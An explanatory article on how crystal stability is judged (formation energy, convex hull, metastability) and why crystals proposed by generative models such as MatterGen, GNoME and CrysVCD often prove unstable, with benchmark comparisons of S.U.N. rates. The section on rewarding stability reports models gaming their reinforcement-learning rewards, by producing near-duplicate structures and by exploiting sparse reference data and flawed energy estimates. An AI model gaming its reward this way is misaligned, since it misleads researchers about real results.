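# Why AI-proposed materials often prove unstable, and why they must be made in a laboratory to be confirmed

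## What it means for a crystal to be stable

Inorganic crystals are solids whose atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern and are not arranged in carbon-based molecules, as they are in sugar or a crystallized protein. Examples include table salt, the silicon in computer chips and the metal oxides in battery electrodes. Chemists have published a few hundred thousand such structures over the past century, a small part of what could exist. Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020) point out in *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* that there are about 1.6 million ways to choose four elements from the roughly 80 that matter to technology. Simple chemical rules allow some ten billion four-element formulas.

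Researchers cannot make every possible crystal in a laboratory, so they first calculate which ones are likely to hold together. In recent years they have also trained generative models, AI systems that learn from known crystals and output new ones. These models now generate millions of structures, but laboratories have confirmed few of them as new compounds. Many fail the first check, which is for stability. "Stable" has a narrow technical meaning in this field, and a crystal can be reclassified as stable or unstable without any change in the crystal itself.

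### The structure and its energy

A crystal's description starts with its unit cell, the smallest block whose copies, stacked in every direction, fill the whole solid. Three edge lengths and three angles fix the cell's shape. The positions of the atoms inside it are the crystal's sites, and the ratio of the elements is its composition. In the simplest form of barium titanate, BaTiO3, the cell is a cube about 0.4 nanometres on a side, with barium at the corners, titanium in the centre and oxygen in the middle of each face. Neighbouring cubes share the corners and faces, so each cell contains the equivalent of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard text file for this data, the Crystallographic Information File, which many generative models read or write.

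Crystals with the same chemical formula can differ in how their atoms are arranged. Carbon, for example, can form graphite or diamond. Chemists call such alternatives polymorphs. A real crystal may also have compositional disorder, meaning that two or more elements randomly occupy the same kind of site.

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate quantum calculation for solids. Given the elements and their positions, a program works out how the electrons are distributed among the atoms and calculates the total energy and the force on each atom. Researchers then let the atoms shift and the cell change shape until the energy stops falling, a step called relaxation. The result normally applies to a perfect, endlessly repeating crystal at absolute zero, so it leaves out heat, missing atoms, surfaces and the boundaries between grains. Disorder is also a problem, because the methods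 behind the largest open databases need a cell with exactly one element on each site. Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* that researchers have to replace a disordered crystal with an ordered approximation, and that there is more than one way to choose it.

DFT is slow when there are millions of candidates. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on DFT results to estimate energies and forces thousands of times faster. One training set, *MatPES-R2SCAN-2025.2* by Kaplan, Liu and colleagues, contains 386,544 structures with DFT energies and forces. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) estimates that assessing one material takes hours with DFT, minutes with a learned potential, and days by experiment.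 But a potential reproduces the errors in its DFT training data and adds its own, which tend to be larger for crystals unlike those in the training set.

### Formation energy and the convex hull

A total energy from DFT means little until one compares it with something. The simplest comparison is with the pure elements. A compound's formation energy is its total energy minus the energy of the same atoms as separate elements. For barium titanate, Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* writes it as

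ΔE = E(BaTiO3) − μ(Ba) − μ(Ti) − 3μ(O)

where each μ is the energy per atom of the pure element. Dividing by the five atoms in the formula gives a figure in electronvolts (eV) per atom. Smaller differences come in thousandths of an electronvolt, or meV; 10 meV per atom is about 1 kilojoule per mole of atoms. A negative formation energy means that the elements release energy when they combine.

A crystal must be stable against breaking down into its elements, but that is far from enough. It can also turn into other compounds, which are usually the greater threat to its stability. The convex hull accounts for these compounds. At each composition, it is the lowest energy reachable by any known compound or mixture of compounds. A candidate's energy above the hull is the energy it could release by turning into the lowest-energy alternative.

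Suppose two imaginary elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. The elements have a formation energy of zero by definition, and AB has a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom. On a plot of formation energy against the fraction of B atoms, A is at 0, AB at one half and B at 1. Straight lines from A to AB and from AB to B form a V, which is the hull. Each point on a line gives the energy of a mixture of the two solids at its ends.

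Suppose a model proposes A3B, with a formation energy of −0.20 eV per atom. One atom in four is B, so its composition is halfway between A and AB, where the line is at −0.25 eV per atom. One unit of A3B could decompose into two atoms of A and one unit of AB, releasing 0.05 eV per atom. The candidate is therefore 50 meV per atom above the hull, even though its formation energy is negative.

Then somebody finds another compound, A2B, at −0.45 eV per atom. A third of its atoms are B, and the old line stood at about −0.33 at that composition, so A2B lies well below it and becomes a new corner of the hull. The hull at A3B's composition now follows the line from A to A2B. A3B is one quarter B, which puts it three quarters of the way along that line, where the hull is at 0.75 × −0.45, or about −0.34 eV per atom. A3B is now about 138 meV per atom above the hull.

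| Solid | Fraction of B | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Above the hull before A2B (meV per atom) | Above the hull after A2B (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3B | 0.25 | −0.20 | 50 | 138 |
| A2B | 0.33 | −0.45 | not yet known | 0 |
| AB | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A newly found compound can overturn an earlier claim of discovery. If A3B's formation energy had been −0.30 eV per atom, it would have been 50 meV per atom below the first hull, and its finders could fairly have announced a stable compound. Adding A2B would then have left A3B about 38 meV per atom above the new hull.

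Adding a compound can only lower the hull or leave it unchanged, because the hull is the lowest energy over all available mixtures. If the energies are right, a compound found to be unstable will therefore remain so, but one found to be stable has only been compared with the compounds known so far. Schlesinger and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Where a database lacks an important competing phase (another compound of the same elements), the calculated energy above the hull is too low. For the same reason, Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025) built the hull for *LEMAT-GENBENCH*, a benchmark for generative models, from about five million structures. They report that a smaller reference set can make generated crystals look substantially more stable.

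With three elements the lines become triangles, and with more elements the geometry is harder to draw, but a computer finds the lowest-energy mixture in the same way. Bartel and colleagues computed formation energies and energies relative to competing compounds for 85,014 compositions. The formation energies averaged −1.42 eV per atom, while the energies relative to competing compounds averaged 0.06 eV per atom. Apart from the roughly 3 percent of compounds with no competing compound, the two showed effectively no linear correlation. About 60 percent of the compositions lay above the hull.

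Deciding whether a crystal is stable therefore depends on small differences between large numbers, so DFT's errors matter. Bartel and colleagues put its typical disagreement with measured formation energies at 0.1 to 0.2 eV per atom, two to four times the 50 meV in the example above. The comparison still works much of the time because DFT errors tend to be similar for similar compounds and partly cancel in the subtraction. For many decomposition reactions, the error falls to about 0.04 eV per atom. Mixing energies from different sources spoils this cancellation, so a learned potential's energy for a candidate should be compared with a hull computed with the same potential, as Betala and colleagues do.

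### Metastable crystals

Many real crystals lie above the hull. These crystals are metastable, meaning they could lower their energy by changing into something else but may survive for a very long time. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its carbon atoms cannot easily rearrange. A crystal can be metastable against another arrangement of the same formula, as the gamma form of Fe2O3 is, or against separating into different compounds, as FeAlO3 is against separating into Fe2O3 and Al2O3.

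Sun, Dacek and colleagues (2016), in *The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability*, measured how common metastability is among 29,902 crystals that experimenters had reported. About half were metastable, and these had a median energy above the hull of 15 meV per atom and a 90th percentile of 67 meV per atom. The range depends on chemistry: nitrides, with their strong bonds, had a median of 63 meV per atom and a 90th percentile of 195 meV per atom.

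Figures like these are the basis for the common practice of keeping any candidate up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The practice is reasonable as a coarse filter, but the survey covered only crystals that people had already made. It cannot give the odds that a proposed crystal at 50 meV per atom can be made, since that would also require a count of the failures. Sun and colleagues warn that a low energy does not guarantee that a crystal can be made. They suggest that most of the metastable crystals we observe formed under conditions where they had the lowest free energy, such as high pressure or a very small grain size, and persisted after those conditions changed. If so, a candidate that never has the lowest free energy under any conditions may be impossible to make even at 20 meV per atom.

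A crystal is very unlikely to form in a laboratory if its energy is higher than that of the amorphous solid, a glass-like state of the same composition with no repeating pattern. *Thermodynamic limit for synthesis of metastable inorganic materials*, a 2018 paper in *Science Advances*, proposed this limit, which agreed with what chemists know of more than 700 polymorphs in 41 material systems. The limit varies a good deal from one system to another.

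Energy above the hull also doesn't show whether a crystal is dynamically stable, meaning that small displacements of its atoms raise its energy. A crystal without this property is like a ball on a saddle, which rolls back if pushed one way but rolls off if pushed the other. Betala and colleagues note that a crystal inside the 0.1 eV window may be dynamically unstable, in which case it is not metastable.

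Temperature can move crystals onto or off the hull. Heat favours solids whose atoms have more freedom to vibrate or swap places, and the calculation at absolute zero omits this effect. Schlesinger and colleagues compare two lanthanum oxides that chemists have made, LaNb3O9 and LaGaO3, which lie 31 and 33 meV per atom above the hull. Heating brings LaNb3O9 closer to stability and takes LaGaO3 further away.

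### Making a crystal from powders

Chemists usually make such compounds by solid-state synthesis. They choose starting powders, called precursors, that between them contain the right elements, weigh them in the right ratio, grind them together and heat the mixture in a furnace, often for many hours. For LaGaO3, the precursors can be equal molar amounts of lanthanum oxide, La2O3, and gallium oxide, Ga2O3. After the product cools, the chemists identify it, usually by powder X-ray diffraction, which measures the angles at which the powder scatters X-rays.

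The powders do not melt in the furnace, so atoms have to migrate from grain to grain, and the first compound to form where two grains touch may not be the one the chemist wants. LaNb3O9, for example, is hard to make because its precursors, La2O3 and Nb2O5, release substantially more energy by forming LaNbO4 instead. Any LaNb3O9 that does form can also react with leftover precursor to give LaNbO4.

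Unwanted products are common even in published work. Lee, Cruse and colleagues (2025), in *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model*, extracted 80,806 syntheses from the literature and found impurities in 18,869 of them, or 23 percent. In some cases the impurity formed even though the intended compound was much more stable. The share across all attempts is probably higher, because chemists seldom publish failed experiments.

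### Four separate claims

An announcement of a new AI-designed material may involve four claims, and evidence for any one of them is weak evidence for the others.

A crystal is computed to be stable when a calculation, using a particular version of DFT and a particular list of competing phases, finds nothing lower in energy. Whether chemists can make it depends on the recipe as well as the crystal. Computed stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crystal to be made. Diamond lies above the convex hull, yet people manufacture it by the tonne, while a compound on the hull may never appear because a competitor forms faster.

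A crystal is new if nobody has reported it before, and the strength of that claim depends on where one has looked. Betala and colleagues found that checking against a smaller database can substantially overstate novelty, just as it overstates stability.

A useful material has a property that somebody wants and is affordable to produce and handle. Calculations can suggest that a material is useful, but confirming it takes a sample. In work reported by Berkeley Lab (2026), researchers screened more than 5,000 candidates by computer for magnets that change temperature in a magnetic field, then made one of them, Mn1+xSb, which shows promise for cooling. Such cases are scarce partly because measurements are scarce. According to the laboratory, less than one percent of compounds in the open literature have experimental data.

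### The two main databases

The Materials Project, a free database of computed crystals that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory launched in 2011, appears in nearly all work on this subject. By January 2026 it had more than 200,000 materials, with their energies, distances from the hull and, for some, electronic or mechanical properties. Many of the structures come from experiments. Others are hypothetical, including about 117,000 from GNoME, Google DeepMind's crystal-search system, and more GNoME structures are to be added.

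The Materials Project's stability figures change from release to release. Its *Database Versions* records that the October 2026 release corrected the code that combines energies from different versions of DFT, which changed stability data and phase diagrams without any new experiments.

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), maintained by the German institute FIZ Karlsruhe, is the main record of published structures, going back to 1913. It gives atom positions and how fully each site is occupied, so it can describe disordered crystals that the Materials Project has to approximate. It held 335,032 structures in April 2026, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD News*.

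An ICSD entry is much better evidence that a compound exists than a Materials Project entry is, unless the ICSD entry is a theoretical structure. The ICSD has accepted theoretical structures from peer-reviewed papers since 2017, and FIZ Karlsruhe's *About ICSD* counts 35,221 of them among the 327,833 entries of an earlier release, about one in nine. They carry a separate label, and anyone using the ICSD as a list of compounds that exist has to filter them out. Absence from the ICSD is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that nobody has tried to make the compound, or that nobody has reported it.

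## How AI models propose crystals, and why many proposals are unstable

AI models learn to propose crystals by training on structures in databases like the Materials Project. Some models turn random noise into a crystal, some swap elements in known crystals, and some write the crystal as text. None of these methods guarantees that the crystal will have a low energy, and much of the instability comes from how the models learn.

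### How MatterGen turns noise into a crystal

MatterGen, from Microsoft Research, is a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually corrupts their training examples. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained MatterGen on 607,683 crystals that were stable according to DFT calculations and had up to 20 atoms per cell. The crystals came from two large databases of calculations, the Materials Project and Alexandria.

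The process has to add noise to a crystal's elements, atom positions and cell, and each needs its own kind. The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* gives the mathematics. At every step, each atom has a small chance of becoming a blank, with no element assigned. A blank never turns back into an element, so by the end every atom is blank. If the chance were 0.5 percent at each of 1,000 steps, fewer than one atom in a hundred would still have its element.

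Each atom's position receives small random nudges. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 along each edge of the cell, and an atom that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one, so a nudge of 0.10 moves an atom from 0.95 to 0.05. After enough nudges, the atom is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell. The nudges are divided by the cube root of the number of atoms, because cells with more atoms have longer edges and the same fractional nudge would move an atom further. The cell itself drifts towards a cube with the average atomic density of the training data.

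A neural network then learns to reverse this corruption. During training, it receives a corrupted crystal and the amount of noise added, and it predicts the original elements and the direction in which the positions and cell should move. The network is designed so that rotating the whole crystal or choosing a different origin does not meaningfully change its prediction.

To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts with blank atoms at random positions in a random cell. The network removes a little noise at a time, filling in elements and shifting atoms, until the crystal is complete. Models of this type usually need about 1,000 steps. When Zeni and colleagues relaxed MatterGen's crystals with DFT, the atoms in 95 percent of them moved by less than 0.0076 nanometres on average, about a seventh of the radius of a hydrogen atom. The crystals are therefore very close to a local energy minimum, where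 any small shift of the atoms would raise the energy. That minimum can still be well above the convex hull.

### Steering towards a property

A company looking for a hard coating or a strong magnet needs a crystal with that particular property as well as stability. Zeni and colleagues therefore added small trainable modules to each layer of the network and trained them on crystals with known values of a property. They had 605,000 crystals with a calculated magnetic density, 42,000 with a band gap (which determines whether a solid conducts electricity) and only 5,000 with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression.

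At each denoising step the network then makes two predictions, one with the target value as an extra input and one without it. The model combines them:

guided direction = w × (direction with the target) + (1 − w) × (direction without it)

With w = 1 the model follows the prediction for the target, while with w = 2 it goes past that prediction, exaggerating whatever distinguishes crystals with the property from crystals in general. *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses w = 2 in its own model, CrysVCD.

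### How GNoME searched for crystals

GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced in late 2023, produced candidate crystals with older methods and used neural networks only to predict which ones had a low energy (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*).

Most of the successful candidates came from substitution, in which the program took a known crystal and replaced one element with another that often plays the same role. It could also make a partial substitution, replacing only some of an element's atoms. For example, replacing one titanium atom instead of both in Ba2Ti2O6, which is two units of barium titanate, gives a crystal with two different metals alternating in the titanium positions. About 61 percent of GNoME's final stable crystals came from partial substitutions.

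A second search started from formulas alone. If a network predicted that a formula would be within 50 meV per atom of stability, the program generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms, following some simple symmetry rules, and relaxed them with DFT. Some of these relaxations never converged, and for certain formulas most failed.

The substitutions produced more than a billion candidates, far too many for DFT. Ten networks estimated each crystal's energy at 20 volumes between 80 and 120 percent of the original, because swapping an element usually leaves the bond lengths wrong. Merchant and colleagues compared the estimates with the energies of known competing phases, ran DFT on the most promising candidates and added the results to the training data. They repeated the cycle six times. The typical error in predicted energy fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom, and the share of selected structures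 that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent.

GNoME's 80 percent success rate was measured after a filter had removed nearly all the candidates, so it isn't comparable to the share of stable crystals in a generative model's raw output. GNoME also checked energies at every stage, whereas a diffusion model normally generates crystals without calculating their energies.

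### Language models that write crystal files

A crystal file is plain text, so a language model can learn to write one the way it learns to write sentences, by predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. According to *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (De Breuck, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the usual method is to take a large model trained on general text and train it further on crystal files.

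One crystal has many correct text descriptions, because the atoms can be listed in any order and the origin can be anywhere in the cell. MatterGen's network is built to treat these descriptions as the same crystal, but a language model has to learn that they are, for instance from many rewritten copies of each training file. It also has to write the geometry accurately as strings of digits. Some systems therefore use a language model to draft the crystal and a diffusion-type model to refine it.

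### Why the proposals are often unstable

All these kinds of generative model are trained to make the crystals in their training data as probable as possible. De Breuck and colleagues point out that if crystals occurred with the probabilities of thermal equilibrium, in proportion to exp(−E/kT), where E is energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature, then the most probable crystals would also have the lowest energy. A model that learned these probabilities would therefore learn which crystals have low energy, even without being trained on energies.

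Crystal databases contain what chemists chose to study and what computational groups chose to calculate, so they are not samples from thermal equilibrium. Metni and colleagues note that some elements, symmetries and structure types are strongly over-represented, and that the effect on generative models is hard to measure because there is no unbiased database for comparison. A new crystal can thus resemble thousands of known ones because its family is heavily studied. The resemblance is some evidence of stability, since most known members of the family are stable, but the training never tests whether the new crystal is stable.

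Stability also depends on compounds that are absent from the model's input. MatterGen's network receives one corrupted crystal at a time, with no list of the other compounds its elements could form. When Zeni and colleagues compared 1,024 of its crystals with the Materials Project hull, 13 percent lay below it. Only 3 percent lay below a fuller hull built from 850,384 structures, though the crystals' energies were unchanged. The share within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull fell only from 78 to 75 percent. The additional competitors mattered mostly at the strict threshold, where a few meV decide whether a crystal counts as stable.

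GNoME accounted for competing phases, but its own discoveries changed the hull. Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the Materials Project. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the hull. GNoME's crystals also displaced from the hull at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials from earlier databases.

The margin for error is also small. Formation energies average −1.42 eV per atom, so a proposed crystal whose formation energy is about 7 percent too high uses up the whole 0.1 eV allowance. Relaxation can correct small errors in the atoms' positions but not the choice of elements, because it never swaps one atom for another.

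A reinforcement learning experiment suggests that a model's choice of elements matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the crystals a model generates, and further training makes high-scoring crystals more likely. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, rewarded a diffusion-like model for crystals that were close to the hull, new and different from one another. Before this training, 13.4 percent of the model's crystals met all three conditions. The share fell to 9.8 percent after training that could change only how the model placed atoms and shaped the cell, but rose to 45.5 percent when training could also change how it chose elements.

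Another difficulty is that generative models are trained mainly on stable crystals, with hardly any examples of near misses. GNoME addressed this through repeated rounds of DFT calculations, in which every candidate found to be unstable became a training example for its energy networks. Cheng and colleagues similarly had CrysVCD generate crystals, labelled each one as stable or unstable by calculation, and trained the model on both groups. Both methods used calculated failures rather than failed laboratory attempts.

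Steering makes the problem worse when the target property is rare. Zeni and colleagues asked MatterGen for crystals with a bulk modulus of 400 gigapascals, but only two of their 5,000 labelled examples were that stiff. The network has to extrapolate from very little data, and the guidance formula pushes it further in a direction it has barely learned. Even so, with a budget of 180 DFT property calculations, they found 106 stable, new structures above 400 gigapascals, against 40 from screening known crystals. These counts do not show what share of the steered samples was unstable. One of CrysVCD's developers told MIT News (*AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*) that when people aimed for either a property or stability, only a single-digit percentage of their materials used to have both.

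### The trade-off between stability and novelty

If stability comes from resembling known crystals, a model's proposals should become less stable as they become more original. Liu, Kazeev and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten generative models in *Crys-JEPA*. They trained all ten on MP-20, a set of Materials Project crystals with no more than 20 atoms per cell. They generated 10,000 crystals with each model, relaxed them with a learned potential and counted a crystal as stable if it was less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The last column of the table gives the S.U.N. rate, the share of crystals that are stable, unique within the batch and novel.

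| Model | Type | Stable (%) | Novel (%) | S.U.N. rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDVAE | early diffusion model | 29.9 | 96.5 | 27.0 |
| CrysLLMGen | language model plus diffusion | 35.1 | 87.4 | 22.9 |
| DiffCSP | diffusion | 45.9 | 83.6 | 30.9 |
| MatterGen, trained on MP-20 | diffusion | 47.0 | 86.6 | 34.6 |
| ADiT | diffusion on a compressed description of the crystal | 69.5 | 58.9 | 30.3 |

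CDVAE's crystals are nearly all novel, but fewer than a third are stable. ADiT's are stable more than twice as often but are much less often novel, and its S.U.N. rate (the share that are stable, unique and novel) is only slightly higher. If stability and novelty were unrelated among ADiT's crystals, about 41 percent would be both, but its S.U.N. rate is 30.3 percent. Duplicates explain some of the gap, which is also consistent with the stable crystals being disproportionately familiar ones.

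The relationship across ten models could have come from other differences in their design. Liu and colleagues therefore pooled 100,000 generated crystals and ranked them by their distance from the training set, using a fixed numerical description of each crystal's structure and composition. Stability fell steadily with distance while novelty rose. They found no part of the ranking where novelty rose much without a loss of stability.

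However, this trade-off describes models trained only on known crystals, and Liu and colleagues improved on it by changing the training data. They trained a network, Crys-JEPA, to convert each crystal into a list of numbers so that crystals with similar formation energies have similar lists. They then generated crystals with an ordinary diffusion model, kept those that were valid, unique and absent from the training set, and ranked them by how closely they matched known crystals made from the same elements. The highest-ranked crystals became extra training data for the diffusion model.

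This nearly doubled the share of crystals that were valid, stable, unique and novel, from 23.3 to 44.9 percent. DFT calculations on 1,000 samples from each model put the share at 47.9 percent, against 26.4 percent for MatterGen. With a larger training set, the shares were 64.1 and 35.1 percent. The gain is a little surprising, because formation energy is a poor guide to stability across all compounds, and Crys-JEPA never calculates a hull. Comparing crystals only with others made of the same elements probably removes much of the problem. The DFT check makes the gain more convincing than a learned potential alone would, but nobody in the study tried to make any of the crystals.

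### CrysVCD and the valence rules

Another way to improve on resemblance is to build in some chemistry. In many compounds, atoms effectively gain or lose electrons. The resulting charges assigned to the atoms, called oxidation states, must add up to zero. The iron oxide magnetite, Fe3O4, has one iron atom at +2, two at +3 and four oxygens at −2, so the total is 2 + 6 − 8 = 0.

CrysVCD checks that charges balance before it generates a crystal structure. A small language model writes a formula that lists elements in particular oxidation states and the number of atoms of each. A filter removes formulas whose charges do not cancel. A diffusion model then keeps the elements fixed and generates the atomic positions and unit cell. Writing a formula takes four or five steps, compared with about 1,000 for the diffusion stage, so the program can reject a bad formula with very little computation.

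Cheng and colleagues used an existing diffusion model, DiffCSP, for the second stage. Their crystals had lower energies above the hull than those from DiffCSP alone, which is good evidence that choosing better formulas helps. After further training on the stable and unstable labels, 85 percent of the crystals were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, and the share that passed a calculation of dynamical stability rose from 49 to 68 percent. MIT News, which reported the work's publication in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2026, calls the 68 percent figure "mechanical stability", but the calculation concerns the crystal's vibrations.

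All these figures come from MatterSim, a learned potential. MatterSim also supplied the labels for the extra training, so part of the improvement may come from CrysVCD learning to produce crystals that MatterSim scores well, including those it scores wrongly. Cheng and colleagues used DFT to check the properties of selected crystals, such as a germanium carbide that they predict would conduct heat well. That compound was already in the Materials Project, though not in CrysVCD's training set. They do not report synthesizing any of the crystals.

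The valence rule also has chemical limits. A balanced formula can still be unstable. FeAlO3, one of the metastable crystals in the last section, balances at 3 + 3 − 6 = 0. Some real compounds also don't balance. Lithium usually has a charge of +1 and silicon in such compounds −4, so Li15Si4 comes to 15 − 16 = −1. Merchant and colleagues cite this compound as their reason for loosening the rule in GNoME, after finding that strict balancing excluded too much. CrysVCD handles some of these cases by exempting formulas whose elements all commonly occur in alloys. Its rules can describe 97.6 percent of the crystals in the part of MP-20 that it covers, which excludes the lanthanides and actinides. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss valuable materials with exotic oxidation states.

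Researchers can also constrain a crystal's geometry instead of its charges. *Structural constraint integration in a generative model* (2026) describes SCIGEN, which makes a generative model produce crystals with a chosen lattice pattern. The team made two of the predicted materials, TiPd0.22Bi0.88 and Ti0.5Pd1.5Sb, in the laboratory. These two successes show that the approach can lead to real compounds, but give little evidence of how often it does.

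### Rewarding stability directly

Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch between resemblance and stability by making low energy part of the training goal. But a model can learn to raise its score without producing better materials. Park and Walsh (2025), in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for crystals that were stable, new and unlike the others in the batch. The model came to produce almost only one composition, with slight changes to the cell and atom positions that made each version count as a different structure. Adding a reward for variety across the whole batch prevented this.

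Prakash and colleagues had several similar problems. Their model found combinations of elements for which the database held almost no competing phases and the learned potential gave unrealistically low energies. It also learned to pack the atoms of a single element in unfamiliar ways, such as a different arrangement of magnesium. These packings were close to the hull and matched nothing in the database, so they passed as new materials. In a run without safeguards, they made up 53.5 percent of the apparent successes.

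The final version penalizes single elements and any crystal more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, since such a low energy almost certainly means that the potential has failed. It neither rewards nor penalizes crystals where fewer than 12 known phases lie near the hull. With these changes the model reached the 45.5 percent mentioned above, and DFT agreed with the learned potential on 63 of the 67 crystals that Prakash and colleagues checked. Nearly a quarter of the successes still relied on hulls with few known phases.

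The improvement was also confined to crystals near the hull. Of 2,500 generated crystals, 7 were new, unique and on or below the hull, compared with 8 before the training. Generating many crystals with the original model and keeping the best gave 72. The shape of the reward probably explains part of this. A crystal 50 meV per atom above the hull lost only 0.05 points, while being new and unique was worth a full point, so moving a crystal from near the hull onto it added little reward. *CrystalReasoner* (2026) identifies the same weakness in rewards that fall linearly with energy, and proposes a curve that is steepest near the hull and flattens out for very unstable crystals.

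The S.U.N. rate also depends on how many crystals a model generates. Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, used a stability reward to train another diffusion model. Its rate was 15.55 percent for 10,000 crystals and 10.32 percent for 100,000. A rival model's rate fell further, from 15.05 to 7.70 percent, so the two models were almost equal in the smaller test but clearly different in the larger one.

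## How many proposals are stable

Zeni and colleagues (2025) reported that 39 percent of the crystals MatterGen generated were stable, unique and novel (the S.U.N. rate). On LeMat-GenBench, a benchmark by Betala and colleagues, MatterGen's rate was 0.1 percent, or two crystals out of 2,500. The figures differ because the two groups tested versions of MatterGen trained on different data and defined "stable," "unique" and "novel" differently.

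### The choices behind an S.U.N. rate

How many proposed crystals count as stable depends on the energy threshold. Betala and colleagues count a crystal as stable only if its energy above the hull is zero or less. They report a separate M.S.U.N. rate for metastable crystals, which lie above the hull by up to 0.1 eV per atom. Zeni and colleagues call everything up to 0.1 eV per atom stable. They point out that the one crystal they synthesized lies 0.024 eV per atom above the hull, so a threshold of zero would have excluded it. In a batch of 1,024 MatterGen crystals, the S.U.N. rate was 39 percent at the 0.1 eV threshold and 1.7 percent, or 17 crystals, at a threshold of zero.

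Some of those 17 would surprise a chemist, such as KCl8 and AlI7, because potassium normally binds one chlorine atom and aluminium binds three iodine atoms. Three of the 17 have no symmetry beyond the repetition of the cell, which is rare in nature. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that such crystals may be on the hull only because competing phases are missing.

The stability and novelty checks both depend on the size of the reference database, which varies from paper to paper. The 2023 preprint of *MatterGen* used 1,081,850 structures. The 2025 paper used 850,384 for the hull and added 117,652 disordered crystals for the novelty check. The benchmark uses *LeMat-Bulk*, which merges the Materials Project, Alexandria and a third database of calculations, OQMD, into about five million structures. A reference database also excludes the other crystals generated in the same batch, so Zeni and colleagues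 normally count two generated crystals as stable even if one would push the other off the hull. This effect removed more than four-fifths of GNoME's apparent discoveries.

Zeni and colleagues relax every crystal with DFT before scoring it, whereas Betala and colleagues score crystals as submitted to measure what the model itself produces. Betala and colleagues accept that this probably understates the S.U.N. rate.

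Whether a crystal counts as "unique" or "novel" depends on the program used to compare it with others. The usual one, StructureMatcher, by default counts two crystals as the same even if their cells differ by 20 percent in edge lengths and 5 degrees in angles, and their atoms are slightly shifted. Looser matching finds more duplicates and so lowers the rate. Zeni and colleagues wrote a looser matcher that also counts two crystals as the same if they differ only because similar elements have traded places. With it, MatterGen's S.U.N. rate fell from 44 to 39 percent, and the number of successes in a search for strong magnets fell from 248 to 59.

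A published rate may also cover only a selected group of crystals. Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate 10,240 crystals for each of 27 combinations of elements, relaxed them with a learned potential and ran DFT on the 100 from each combination with the lowest predicted energies. The S.U.N. rate in these selected sets was 84 percent for well-explored combinations and 49 percent for unexplored ones, but the sets were roughly the best 1 percent of the output. With a threshold of zero, the rate across all 27 combinations was under 5 percent. Thirteen combinations had no successes, and the combination of chlorine, erbium and indium accounted for almost a third of all successes.

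### One batch through the benchmark

Betala and colleagues take 2,500 crystals from each model and first discard invalid ones, such as those with atoms less than 0.07 nanometres apart or with charges that cannot balance. Three learned potentials then estimate the energy of each remaining crystal. Each potential has its own hull, and the benchmark averages the three results. It then removes duplicates and crystals already in LeMat-Bulk.

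The table follows two batches through these steps. PLaID++ is a language model whose developers used reinforcement learning to reward stability.

| Crystals remaining | MatterGen | PLaID++ |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Valid | about 2,390 | 2,400 |
| Stable (on or below the hull) | 12 | 159 |
| Stable and unique | 12 | 109 |
| Stable, unique and novel | 2 | 22 |
| Metastable (up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull) | 900 | 1,689 |
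| Metastable and unique | 887 | 1,307 |
| Metastable, unique and novel | 395 | 194 |

Nearly all of MatterGen's crystals are valid, but about 1,480 of the valid ones lie more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. More than half of the metastable crystals and ten of the twelve stable ones are not novel. By the benchmark's counts, roughly 80 percent of the crystals in MatterGen's batch that were already in the database are within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, compared with fewer than a quarter of the novel ones.

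PLaID++ produces 13 times as many stable crystals as MatterGen, but it also produces more duplicates, and most of its stable crystals are already known. Its S.U.N. rate, the share of its crystals that are stable, unique and novel, is 0.9 percent, which is still the highest of the 12 generative models that Betala and colleagues tested. The other eleven are at 0.3 percent or lower, and the differences among them are mostly noise, since a model with four successes may easily be no better than one with two.

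The strict figures are also sensitive to small changes in the energies. According to their public leaderboard, Betala and colleagues recomputed all the energy-based results in November 2026 with corrected potentials. An earlier version of their paper listed 2.0 percent of MatterGen's crystals as stable, with six S.U.N. crystals, and 12.4 percent of PLaID++'s as stable. The current figures for the same crystals are 0.5 and 6.4 percent. MatterGen's metastable share changed much less, from 33.4 to 36.0 percent.

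### Why the two rates differ

Most of the gap between 39 and 0.1 percent comes from differences in training data and in whether metastable crystals count. The 39 percent is for a version of MatterGen trained on 607,683 crystals. The benchmark tested a version trained on the much smaller MP-20 set, for which Zeni and colleagues report 22 percent. That figure includes metastable crystals. Counting the benchmark's 395 metastable successes along with its two stable ones gives a comparable 15.9 percent.

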